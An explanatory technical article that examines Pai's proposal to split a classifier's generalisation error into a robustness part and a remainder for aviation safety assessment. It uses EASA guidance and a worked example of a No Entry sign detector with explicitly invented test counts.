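# Splitting generalisation error into a robustness part and a remainder for safety assessment

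## Generalisation error as a probability of failure

The generalisation error of a machine learning model is its average error over all the inputs it will receive in use, rather than over those used to train or test it. For a classifier, this error equals the probability of a wrong answer to a random input. Safety engineers already work with probabilities of this kind. In civil aviation, a safety assessment sets a quantitative safety objective for each harmful event, which is the highest acceptable average probability of that event. For an event of minor severity, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derived error limits for a neural network from such an objective, and suggested in passing that engineers could divide the network's generalisation error into a part due to robustness failures and a remainder.

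The network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, so that the aircraft can warn a distracted crew. A hypothetical test set for such a detector contains 20,000 camera images, each with one sign.

### Which inputs arrive, and how often

A trained model is a function f that turns an input x, here an image, into an answer. Some answers are correct and others are not, so the model's average error depends on how often each input occurs. The operating distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, gives the probability P(x) that the next input the model receives in use is x. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) represents it as a probability density over the whole input space.

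Nobody can write down P for camera images, but developers can write down an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions and inputs for which the model should work. For a sign detector, it might cover the distance to the sign, the visibility, the height of the sun and the dirt on the sign. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, asks for the "range and distribution" of such parameters. The distribution is harder to specify than the range. Two airports can stay within the same visibility limits while one has fog in 5% of its images and the other in 20%.

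EASA also separates the ODD of the learnt component from the less detailed operational domain of the whole system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which Pai co-wrote, states that engineers understand the step from one to the other less well than its counterpart in conventional aviation systems. The 2024 guidance is not definitive, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The consultation on them opened on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

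### From loss to generalisation error

A loss function ℓ scores the model's answer f(x) against the correct answer y. Zero-one loss is the simplest: it is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ. The generalisation error R, which textbooks also call the population risk, is the expected loss over the operating distribution:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here P(x, y) is the probability that input x arrives and that y is the correct answer to it, and the sum runs over all such pairs. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.)

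Since P is unknown, nobody can calculate R exactly. Developers instead calculate the empirical risk, the average loss on a dataset D of n examples:

R̂(D) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With zero-one loss, this is the share of items the model gets wrong. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 1,400 of the 20,000 test images. Its empirical risk on the test data is then 1,400 / 20,000 = 0.07. Every image contains a sign, so a miss is the only possible error and 0.07 is also the false negative rate. Pai likewise restricts the analysis to scenes with a sign, so it does not cover false alarms.

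Suppose also that the detector misses 1,500 signs in 50,000 training images, an empirical risk of 0.03. The training figure is too favourable as a guide to use, because the learning algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those very images. The generalisation gap measures by how much:

generalisation gap = R − R̂(train) ≈ R̂(test) − R̂(train) = 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04

A small gap is no comfort by itself. A detector that misses 30% of the signs in both datasets has a gap of zero.

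The test figure is a fair estimate of R only if the test images come from the operating distribution. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) run into this problem in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, where they want to use bounds on generalisation error in hazard analysis. Their method adds difficult cases to the training data until the bound is good enough, but these additions may break the usual theory's assumption that training and test data share one distribution.

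EASA defines generalisation capability as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, whereas R refers to the distribution in use. The two distributions are the same when the training data represent operating conditions. Otherwise there is a distribution shift, and a model can generalise well by EASA's definition but have a poor R. Confidence bounds account for random variation in sampling a test set, but not for sampling it from the wrong distribution.

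### The identity, and what it assumes

Write 1[f(x) ≠ y] for a quantity that is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. This is exactly the zero-one loss, so:

R = Σ P(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

= the sum of P(x, y) over those pairs for which f(x) ≠ y

= Pr(f(x) ≠ y)

The second line drops the terms that contain a zero. The remaining terms sum to the probability of all the cases the model answers wrongly, which is the probability of failure on a random input.

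Pai states this as a theorem about binary classification, but the argument also holds for more than two classes, provided the loss is zero-one. Under squared error, which is common for models that predict a number, R is an average of squared distances and can exceed 1, so it cannot be a probability.

Pai's proof takes a slightly different route and ends in a sum over inputs alone, R = Σ P(x) · 1[the model gets x wrong]. That step assumes that each input has a single correct answer. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point to images that two people label differently. Such disagreement leaves a minimum error rate that no classifier can beat, the Bayes error. R still equals the failure probability, since the three lines above never used the assumption, but the model's answer on an ambiguous image is no longer simply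 right or wrong. This hardly matters for a sign in clear daylight. It could matter for a sign in dense fog, where two people might well disagree about whether the image shows a sign at all, and a robustness figure depends on images of that sort.

Calling generalisation error a probability of failure also assumes that every wrong answer is a failure, as Pai does. Kaindl and Kramer call a wrong answer an error and reserve "failure" for a component that has completely lost its ability to perform its function. EASA's glossary also distinguishes errors from failures. Under zero-one loss, R cannot follow the narrower usage because it counts only wrong answers. A single wrong answer also does not necessarily endanger anyone. Pai's system looks for a sign in twelve successive images before it decides, so it can miss the sign in a few of them and still raise the alert.

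### How a deterministic model can fail at random

A model that no longer learns in use is deterministic, so an image that leads to a miss once will lead to a miss every time. Long before neural networks became common, software engineers argued about whether such a system can have a probability of failure. One of the engineers interviewed for *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) says that failures can count as a random process because the space of inputs is so large. The same engineer recalls that many experts thought probability had no place in the subject, since software fails because people put faults in it, and that contractors went further and said their software did not fail.

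Aviation has mostly agreed with the sceptics. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead, while numerical safety objectives apply only to hardware. Putting a learnt model into the same probability calculation as the hardware therefore departs from normal practice, and Pai defends it with the identity above.

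The defence works because the randomness is in which inputs arrive. Although the model determines which inputs fail, how often they arrive depends on where it is used. In the example of the two airports, a detector that missed every sign in fog and no others would have a failure probability of 0.05 at the clearer airport and 0.20 at the foggier one, even though the model is identical at both. A failure probability is therefore a property of a model together with an operating distribution. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same argument about chatbots, that people who use one model for different things can face different probabilities of failure.

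R is the probability of failure on a single input picked at random, and applying it to a run of twelve video frames takes a further assumption. Neighbouring frames look alike, so misses will tend to cluster, perhaps all during one approach to a sign in fog. An R of 0.07 therefore does not mean that every hundred successive frames will contain seven misses.

The sign detector's answer depends only on the current image, which makes it simpler in this respect than much other software. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) treats a program's output as a fixed function of its whole history of inputs. For such a program, an "input" in the definition of R would have to be an entire sequence.

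R also leaves out an assessor's uncertainty about whether a claim such as "the failure probability is below one in ten thousand" is true. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty in the world about which input comes next, which is the only kind R expresses. More testing can make an assessor surer of the value of R without changing R itself.

Generalisation error corresponds to a measure that reliability engineers already use, the probability of failure on demand. The safety standard IEC 61508 applies this measure to systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For systems in continuous operation, such as flight control software, engineers normally count failures per unit of time. If each camera image is a demand, the generalisation error under zero-one loss has the same formula as the probability of failure on demand, and Zhao and colleagues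 use the two terms interchangeably. Both are the proportion of failures in an endless series of independent demands. The two are equal only if every wrong answer stops the system from performing its safety function, because the IEC measure covers only those failures. Confusing two harmless signs, for example, raises a classifier's generalisation error but not its probability of dangerous failure.

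### Two meanings of robustness

Engineers use "robustness" for at least two different properties, and the size of any robustness part depends on which one they have in mind.

One is tolerance of small disturbances: a slight change to an input should not change the answer much. EASA calls this the stability of the model and writes it as a condition on pairs of inputs:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

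This condition requires inputs closer together than δ to give outputs closer together than ε. The disturbance may come from an attacker searching for a damaging change, or it may be natural, such as slight blur; the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) treats these as the two main branches of the subject. The condition does not depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a detector that never reports a sign satisfies it.

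Learning theorists avoid that oddity by changing the loss. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) the loss on an input becomes the largest loss over a set U(x) of permitted neighbours:

worst-case loss = max of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in U(x)

Under zero-one loss, the largest loss over U(x) equals 1 if any permitted disturbance leads to a wrong answer. Its average over the operating distribution is the worst-case error. If U(x) contains x, the worst-case error is at least as large as R, so it cannot be used as a part of R without modification. It also does not depend on how often the damaging disturbance occurs in use, or whether it occurs at all.

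The other property is acceptable behaviour on abnormal inputs. An abnormal input lies outside the normal range of conditions but can still occur in use, like a sign behind fog or in the glare of a low sun. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 test images are abnormal, so that the abnormal share π, the probability that an input met in use is abnormal, is about 0.1. An image of a sign in thick fog need not be a small disturbance of any normal image. The detector might miss the sign in that image and in every image close to it, and so be perfectly stable there but useless. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) draws a similar contrast between small adversarial disturbances and larger shifts in the distribution of images.

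Good average accuracy guarantees neither property. For disturbances, *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) treats accuracy as a property of the whole classifier and robustness as a property of individual predictions, so a model that generalises well can still make fragile predictions. A model can also fail on every abnormal input with little effect on its R if such inputs are rare enough.

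The relation between robustness and generalisation is partly a matter of convention. EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. For a learnt component, it treats generalisation as one part of robustness, and the other part is robustness in adverse conditions, which include edge cases and adversarial inputs. Pai instead treats robustness as part of generalisation, writing the generalisation error as R = R(r) + R(g). Here R(r) is the share of the error that an assessor assigns to failures on abnormal or disturbed inputs, and R(g) is the remainder.

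## The proposal to count robustness failures within generalisation error

Pai's main analysis leaves out robustness. It assumes that the camera works normally, the video signal is uncorrupted, and processing adds nothing harmful to the images before they reach the network. Pai makes the proposal later, in a discussion of what the analysis omits, and offers it only as "a potential way forward for future work".

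### An equation with one undefined term

The proposal consists of the equation R = R(r) + R(g) and a few sentences around it. Pai suggests treating R as a measure of "robust generalization" that covers failures from both a lack of robustness and poor generalisation to unseen inputs.

R(g) is whatever remains once an assessor has chosen R(r). Any value of R(r) between 0 and R therefore satisfies the equation, and the split depends entirely on how the assessor defines R(r). For the sign detector, where R is about 0.07, the equation holds for both R(r) = 0.001 and R(r) = 0.069.

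Pai expects the split to let engineers reuse the empirical risk and related measures for robustness. Researchers often measure robustness by the worst-case error, which requires a search for damaging disturbances around each test image. If R(r) is a share of the average error, a developer can estimate it from an ordinary test set by counting the misses that belong to it and dividing by 20,000. The developer can also calculate its generalisation gap by making the same count on the training images. The inequality from which Pai calculates the size of the test set still applies, because it holds for any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits.

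All this counting has to wait until someone decides which misses belong to R(r). Pai's one suggestion is to use the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures. That could mean their frequency among all inputs or among abnormal inputs only, and the two can differ a lot. As an extreme case, suppose all 1,400 of the detector's misses fall on the 2,000 abnormal images:

abnormal and missed, as a share of all images: 1,400 / 20,000 = 0.07

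missed, as a share of abnormal images: 1,400 / 2,000 = 0.70

Only the failure rate among all images, 0.07, can be a part of R, since the rate among abnormal images, 0.70, is ten times R. The 0.70 is probably closer to what most people would mean by the detector's robustness, though. Multiplying it by the abnormal share π, here 0.1, gives the 0.07.

The suggestion is also narrower than the problem Pai describes, which includes fragility under small disturbances as well as abnormal inputs. Counting abnormal images does not capture a sign in clear daylight that the detector would miss if a few pixels changed. Pai leaves the definition of R(r) and its relation to existing robustness measures to future work. Pai also plans to relax the assumptions about image processing and to cover false alarms, without which, Pai concedes, the current requirements are too optimistic. False alarms matter for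 robustness because glare might make a detector report a sign that is not there.

### The comparison with conventional airborne software

Pai counts robustness failures within generalisation error because, Pai argues, failures of learnt models, especially on disturbed or abnormal inputs, stem from an inadequate definition of the ODD and of the distribution of inputs within it. Pai compares this with DO-178C, the guidelines that the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011 for conventional airborne software, under which a lack of robustness counts as a flaw in the requirements.

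Suppose a conventional program calculates braking distance from wheel speed, and crashes when a broken sensor reports a negative speed. The code may still meet its requirements, because nobody specified what it should do with a negative speed. Engineers can fix this by adding that requirement and testing it. A negative speed is then one more specified input, and they need no separate category for the failure.

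The same reasoning applies to the sign detector if its developers write an ODD for clear conditions only. They collect no images of fog or glare, so their test set contains just the 18,000 normal images. In the extreme case above, the detector would have an empirical risk of zero. When fog does occur at the airport, the resulting misses look like a robustness problem. If the developers had included fog in the ODD and given it the right weight in the distribution, those misses would have appeared in the test error.

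This argument is right about measurement, because a distribution that omits a tenth of the inputs received in use will give a misleading estimate of R, whatever the model does. It is much weaker as an explanation of why models fail. The test set in the example already includes the 2,000 abnormal images, at about the rate they occur in use, so if the detector misses some of them, a narrow ODD cannot be the cause.

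The comparison with conventional software does not extend to the remedy. A programmer can write code to satisfy a new requirement, but a developer who adds fog to an ODD can supply more images of fog to the learning algorithm and still cannot be sure what the network will learn from them. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, explain that a formal design specification is generally not feasible for learnt models. The models learn their behaviour from examples and may not learn what their designers wanted.

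Small disturbances are harder still. An ODD for the detector limits conditions such as visibility and the height of the sun. Changing a few pixels alters none of these, so the disturbed image is still inside the ODD. Developers could add disturbed images to the distribution, but they would need to know how often such images occur. They can measure this for ordinary sensor noise but not for attacks, because an attacker chooses the disturbance after studying the model and would choose a different one for a retrained model. The definition of R, however, assumes that the distribution P stays the same whichever model is in use.

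### Inputs that nobody foresaw

R is an average over every input that arrives, so it already includes failures on unforeseen inputs. The difficulty is estimating them. If developers draw their test images at random from recordings of real operation, unforeseen inputs enter the test set at the rate they naturally occur. If developers instead collect images for each condition listed in a written ODD, the test set will omit any condition that isn't listed.

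Random sampling can also miss rare inputs. Take a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 of those met in use. The chance that none appears among 20,000 independent test images is:

(1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.14

Inputs this rare can add at most 0.0001 to R, which is negligible compared with 0.07. They may still matter a great deal to safety if the failures they cause are unusually dangerous, but R doesn't reflect this because it gives every miss the same weight.

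For unforeseen inputs, Pai's diagnosis can therefore be made only after a failure, when an investigator can conclude that the ODD should have covered the input, whatever it was. That may well lead to a better ODD, but it does not give an assessor a number beforehand. R(r) does not either, because nobody can count abnormal images that are not in the data.

Elsewhere in the paper, Pai partly answers this by requiring the surrounding system to ensure that the network receives only inputs consistent with its ODD. Mohseni and colleagues likewise recommend that a model abstain on inputs beyond any reasonably foreseeable change. This is sensible, but a monitor that rejects strange images has its own error rate. In a warning system, rejecting an image of a sign may have the same result as missing the sign.

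A collision-avoidance prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) shows that a perfect score can mean little outside the listed inputs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined neural networks with a lookup table that stores the right answer wherever a network is wrong. Their system for horizontal manoeuvres has 40 networks, and they checked each one at all 53,792 points of a grid of inputs. The networks alone were right at 99.65% of the points on average, and with the lookup table the error on the grid is exactly zero. But the prototype fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards for the real system cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. This is a deliberate simplification that Christensen and colleagues state openly, but the error on the grid would also have been zero if it had been an oversight.

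### Separate requirements in aviation guidance

EASA treats generalisation and robustness as separate requirements, whereas Pai would combine them. Objective LM-04 in Issue 02 (2024) of EASA's concept paper requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance also calls for evidence that the model behaves stably and robustly across the entire ODD, including in extreme conditions and unusual combinations of them.

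These objective numbers are about to change under Proposed Issue 03, which EASA has released for ten weeks of consultation and which extends the guidance to other techniques such as reinforcement learning. It splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, for the generalisation bound estimated in advance, and SU-LM-14, for the check afterwards. It also moves the requirement to verify the trained model against its specification from LM-10 to SU-LM-11. EASA (2026) still described the document as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that formal rulemaking is running in parallel, with a second notice of proposed amendment due in 2026.

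A separate robustness requirement is worth keeping because a limit on R can't distinguish a detector that fails mostly in abnormal conditions from one that doesn't. Suppose two detectors each miss 1,400 of the 20,000 images. The first misses only abnormal images, and so fails on 70% of those. The second handles every abnormal image correctly and misses about 8% of the 18,000 normal ones. Under a limit on R, both detectors pass or both fail, although the first is nearly useless in fog and glare. A separate robustness requirement could exclude the first and still allow the second.

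An assessor could get the same protection from Pai's equation by setting separate limits for R and R(r), but Pai has not yet given the definition of R(r) that this requires. Unlike EASA's stability condition, the equation gives a failure probability that can be used in the rest of a safety assessment. Pai also fairly criticises the existing guidance for not explaining how to derive performance requirements from a safety objective.

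The choice between one requirement and several matters little when engineers can test every input. In the DLR prototype, a single pass through the grid addresses the generalisation objective, the requirements-based check and most of the others. The guarantee covers only the grid points, though, and the system rounds any value in between to the nearest one. Engineers cannot test a camera-based system this way because nobody can list all the images that an aircraft's camera might produce.

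The industry is writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Pai reports that parts of the work on safety objectives have informed the committee behind it. In August 2025 the committee was working on its seventh draft and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. The first issue was to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in use, and to exclude systems whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

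The presentation does not explain how the draft would deal with robustness, but two of its points bear on Pai's proposal. The draft leaves out information security, which seems to put deliberate attacks on a model beyond its scope. Although the committee calls its approach performance-based, it regards a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". That is closer to the traditional view of airborne software than to Pai's.

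### Three types of error that do not add up

Mohseni and colleagues divide the errors of learnt models into generalisation error, distributional error and adversarial error. These are different kinds of quantity and their sum has no meaning, so the division is not a finer version of Pai's split, though it looks like one.

Their generalisation error is R, assuming the training, test and operating data share one distribution. Distributional error is the increase in R when that assumption fails. One cause is covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the correct answer to each stays the same, for instance when the weather or the light changes. Another is a change in how often each answer is the correct one. A model trained on chest X-rays from the summer, when pneumonia is rare, will be given many more cases in winter. This kind of change cannot affect the sign detector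 as long as every image contains a sign. A third cause is inputs that have nothing in common with the training data.

Adversarial error means wrong answers caused by artificial disturbances. Researchers measure it by attacking the model, so the result depends on how good the attack is. Mohseni and colleagues warn that some models resist common attacks only because those attacks cannot calculate what they need from the model, which gives a false impression of robustness. An adversarial error of 0.30 therefore means that a particular attack succeeded on 30% of the images it was tried on, and the model's failure rate in use may be different.

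Whether a failure counts towards generalisation error or distributional error depends on what data the developers collected. A missed sign in fog contributes to the generalisation error if a tenth of the training images show fog or glare, the same share as in use, but to the distributional error if the training images show only clear weather. Pai's argument for a wider ODD amounts to moving such failures from distributional error to generalisation error. This makes them visible in testing but does not in itself prevent them, though the extra training images may make them rarer.

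The line between the two categories is even harder to draw in practice. Mohseni and colleagues cite a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its makers used the same source and procedure as for the original, yet the accuracy of even the best classifiers was highly sensitive to small details of the test data. An assessor may therefore find it hard to say whether a test set matches the operating distribution, let alone assign each failure to one category.

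### Splitting the same error by its origin in learning

Pai's equation is not the only way to divide R. Zhao and colleagues divide it according to what went wrong in building the model. Write R₁ for the lowest error that any network of the chosen architecture could reach, and R₂ for the lowest error that any classifier at all could reach. Then:

R = (R − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + R₂

The difference R − R₁ is the estimation error, which arises because training did not find the best network of this architecture. The difference R₁ − R₂ is the approximation error, which arises because even the best such network falls short of the best possible classifier. The last term, R₂, is the Bayes error, which comes from ambiguous inputs. If R₁ were 0.04 and R₂ were 0.01 for the sign detector, its error of 0.07 would consist of 0.03 from estimation, 0.03 from approximation and 0.01 of Bayes error, which no classifier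 could remove.

Zhao and colleagues use this split to connect evidence from development with a claim about reliability. Work on the training process should reduce the estimation error, the choice of architecture affects the approximation error, and the Bayes error depends on the task and the data. They say all this work aims to bring the estimation and approximation errors to zero, but admit that quantifying the effect of any particular development activity is mostly an unsolved problem.

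The parts of R in one division do not correspond to the parts in the other. A developer can label a single image as abnormal but cannot label a single miss as estimation error, because estimation error is a difference between the averages of two networks. Misses in fog can come from all the sources at once: too few training images with fog, a network too small to make use of them, and fog so dense that nobody could tell whether there is a sign.

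Applying both splits together can make the estimation error for abnormal images alone negative. This would happen if the network with the lowest overall error did worse in fog than the present detector but made up for it in clear weather. The Bayes error does not have this problem, because the best possible classifier gives the most likely answer to every input and so has the lowest achievable error on any group of inputs.

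Under Pai's proposal, therefore, training cannot reduce R(r) below a certain minimum. Extending the ODD to denser fog will tend to raise that minimum, so an assessor who sees R(r) rise after such an extension should not conclude that the detector has got worse.

### Robustness as a reason for a small generalisation gap

In learning theory, robustness can also be something that explains good generalisation. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm robust if the model it produces has a similar loss on a new example and on any training example close to it. To make "close" precise, they divide all possible pairs of input and correct answer into K regions, fixed in advance. The algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training example s and every possible example z in the same region:

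|loss on s − loss on z| ≤ ε

With zero-one loss and ε = 0, this means that in any region containing a training image, the detector is either right about every image or wrong about every image.

Xu and Mannor then prove a bound on the generalisation gap. If the n training examples are independent draws from the operating distribution and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

|R − R̂(train)| ≤ ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

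The two terms bound two sources of difference between the training error and the error on new data. Within a region, the loss on a new example may differ from the loss on a training example by at most ε. Chance may also put too many training examples in one region and too few in another, and the square-root term bounds the total effect of this imbalance.

For the sign detector, n is 50,000 and M is 1. If δ = 0.001 and we generously assume that ε = 0, the bound is about 0.055 with 100 regions, not far above the detector's estimated gap of 0.04. With 1,000 regions it is about 0.17. Above roughly 36,000 regions it exceeds 1 and is useless, since the gap between two error rates can't be larger than 1. Images need far more regions than that, since recording only whether each of 20 pixels is dark or light already produces over a million. As Christensen and colleagues point out, EASA's guidance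 acknowledges that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

The theoretical result is stronger than one would expect from these numbers, because Xu and Mannor also show that a weaker form of their condition is necessary and sufficient for a learning algorithm to generalise, meaning that the gap shrinks to zero as the training data grow. In this sense, an algorithm cannot generalise without some robustness, which might seem to support Pai's decision to treat the two together.

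The support is limited because Xu and Mannor's robustness concerns how much the loss varies within a region, not a share of any error. A detector that never reports a sign has a loss of 1 on every image, so it satisfies their condition with a single region and ε = 0, and its generalisation gap is zero even though its generalisation error is 1. Their theorem also assumes that the training images come from the operating distribution, so it gives no assurance about performance in fog if the detector was trained only on clear-weather images.

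## Dividing failures by the kind of input

Pai's hint about abnormal inputs suggests a simple definition of R(r). An assessor classifies every possible input as normal or abnormal. R(r) is then the probability that the next input is abnormal and the model gets it wrong.

### The partition formula

Let e_A be the error rate on abnormal inputs and e_N the error rate on normal ones. Every failure falls on an input of one kind or the other, so the law of total probability gives:

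R = Pr(abnormal and wrong) + Pr(normal and wrong)

= π · e_A + (1 − π) · e_N

The first term is R(r) and the second is R(g). The formula is exact for any model and any way of sorting the inputs.

The counts below come from a new, invented test set for the sign detector and replace the earlier counts. The set again has 20,000 images with one sign each.

| Images | Number | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
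| Abnormal | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
| Normal | 19,000 | 1,520 | 0.08 |
| All | 20,000 | 2,120 | 0.106 |

The abnormal share π is 1,000 / 20,000 = 0.05, so:

R(r) = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030

R(g) = 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076

R = 0.030 + 0.076 = 0.106

Abnormal images make up 5% of the test set and account for 28% of the misses. If the developers had collected normal images only, the test would have reported an error of 1,520 / 19,000 = 0.080, about a quarter too low. The shortfall is 0.026, slightly less than R(r), because dropping the abnormal images also gives the normal ones more weight:

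R − e_N = π · (e_A − e_N) = 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.026

For the same reason, R(g) is 0.076 although the detector misses 8% of normal images.

R(r) alone does not show how badly the detector performs in abnormal conditions. A detector that missed 30% of abnormal images would also have an R(r) of 0.030 at an airport where 10% of images were abnormal. An assessor should therefore report π and e_A alongside R(r).

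The definition also counts failures regardless of their cause. Even if fog and glare had no effect, the detector would still miss about 80 of the 1,000 abnormal images, the same 8% rate as on normal ones. Those misses count towards R(r) even though they have nothing to do with robustness.

### Normal and abnormal in conventional software testing

In conventional airborne software, the line between normal and abnormal inputs is usually easy to find. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) quotes the DO-178C definition of robustness, which concerns software that keeps working correctly despite "abnormal inputs and conditions". *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020) explains that engineers who follow DO-178C write two sets of tests. Normal-range tests use valid values, including the ends of the valid range,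 while robustness tests use invalid values. For the program that calculates braking distance, a wheel speed of zero belongs in a normal-range test and a negative speed in a robustness test.

In both sets, engineers group the values into equivalence classes and test one representative of each. The values in a class should be so similar that testing one is as good as testing any other. Cantone proposes grouping two inputs together if the program follows the same path through its code for both.

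That rule is of little use for a neural network. The sign detector performs essentially the same arithmetic on every image, so nearly all images would fall into one class. Sorting them by weather does not produce uniform classes either. If the abnormal images formed an equivalence class, e_A would have to be 0 or 1, but here it is 0.60, so an assessor can learn very little from one representative foggy image.

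The distinction between valid and invalid values does not carry over well either. A negative wheel speed is invalid, but the pixel values in a photograph of fog are all valid. The assessor has to classify inputs by conditions such as visibility instead, and decide where normal visibility ends.

The classes must still cover all the inputs and must not overlap, since otherwise the partition formula would omit some failures or count them twice. Cantone shows that similarity alone cannot guarantee this. If two numbers are related whenever they differ by at most 2, then 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. The same problem arises with fog, because an image taken at 800 metres of visibility looks just like one taken at 790 metres, and a series of such small steps leads from clear air to thick fog. A fixed threshold of, say, 500 metres creates two classes that meet the requirement,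 but it separates images at 490 and 510 metres that look almost identical.

Engineers also disagree about inputs at the limit of what the system should handle. DO-178C puts boundary values among the normal-range tests, whereas EASA counts edge cases as adverse conditions. A sign missed at the lowest permitted visibility would belong to R(g) under DO-178C and to R(r) under EASA's convention. Pai mentions "aberrant and limiting inputs" together, separately from normal-range ones, which seems closer to EASA's view.

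### Kinds of data in an ODD

Kaakai, Pai and colleagues classify data more finely in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by its position relative to the ODD. The table applies their categories to the sign detector, with invented examples.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | A sign in clear daylight |
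| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its permitted extreme | Visibility at the permitted minimum |
| Feasible corner case | A corner of the ODD, where several parameters are at their extremes | Minimum visibility and the lowest permitted sun |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A snow-covered sign, if the ODD excludes snow |
| Infeasible corner case | An outlier that combines extremes which do not occur together | The densest fog with the strongest glare |
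| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter it needs | A sign under coloured emergency lights, if the ODD does not mention the colour of light |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside the ODD because of a data error | A night image that a scaling error has brightened |

If an assessor counts nominal data as normal, and strictly defined edge cases and feasible corner cases as abnormal, R(r) will be zero or close to it, because a continuous quantity such as visibility almost never takes exactly its minimum value. An assessor who wants to include edge cases has to widen them into a band, such as the lowest tenth of the permitted range.

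Novelties cause more trouble. Kaakai and colleagues note that monitoring may be unable to detect them in operation, because if developers could recognise the relevant feature, they would already have made it a parameter of the ODD. An assessor who sorts test images by the ODD's parameters will therefore label novelties as normal. If the detector misses the sign under emergency lights, the miss will count towards R(g), although most people would call it a robustness failure. Inliers also pass as normal data, and Kaakai and colleagues suggest catching them by cross-checking against an independent source of input.

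Another way to separate normal from abnormal inputs is by the source of the variation. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by an aviation industry consortium, divides natural changes to an input into minor variation from sensor noise, major variation from degraded or failed sensors, and new operating conditions that the original data represented poorly. Sensor noise affects almost every image, so it can hardly count as abnormal, while a failed sensor clearly does. Poor representation in the data is a bad criterion for R(r), because fog would become normal once the developers had collected enough images of it.

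Redman and colleagues also argue that the source of a variation is largely irrelevant to robustness, since a system that is highly sensitive to input changes is unsafe whether those changes are natural or deliberate. That may be right for a designer, but an assessor needs to know how often each kind of variation occurs to calculate R(r).

The distributions in the ODD can supply some of these frequencies, although *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators have not yet specified how developers should arrive at them. If fog is the only abnormal condition, π is the probability that visibility is below the threshold. With more than one abnormal condition, having a separate distribution for each does not determine π. If 3% of images show fog and 2% show glare, π could be from 0.03 to 0.05,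 depending on how many show both. The example's value of 0.05 assumes that none do.

### Moving the line

A data point's category depends on which boundary it is compared with. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a component that an aircraft uses during take-off. The component's ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Because data from below sea level are scarce, the developers restrict the learnt model inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level. A speed of Mach 0.1 at sea level is then an edge case for the model but nominal for the component. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component.

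Assessors can also move the line between normal and abnormal images. Suppose one assessor counts only the densest fog as abnormal. That leaves 400 abnormal images, and the detector misses 360 of them. Another assessor adds 1,000 images of light haze to the original 1,000 abnormal images, and the detector misses 200 of the hazy ones.

| Abnormal images | Number | Missed | e_A | e_N | R(r) | R(g) | R |
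|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest fog only | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| All fog and glare | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| Fog, glare and haze | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.106 |

The detector and its misses are the same in every row, so R stays at 0.106 while the two parts change. R(r) more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, and a developer could meet a limit of 0.020 on R(r) just by choosing the narrowest definition of abnormal.

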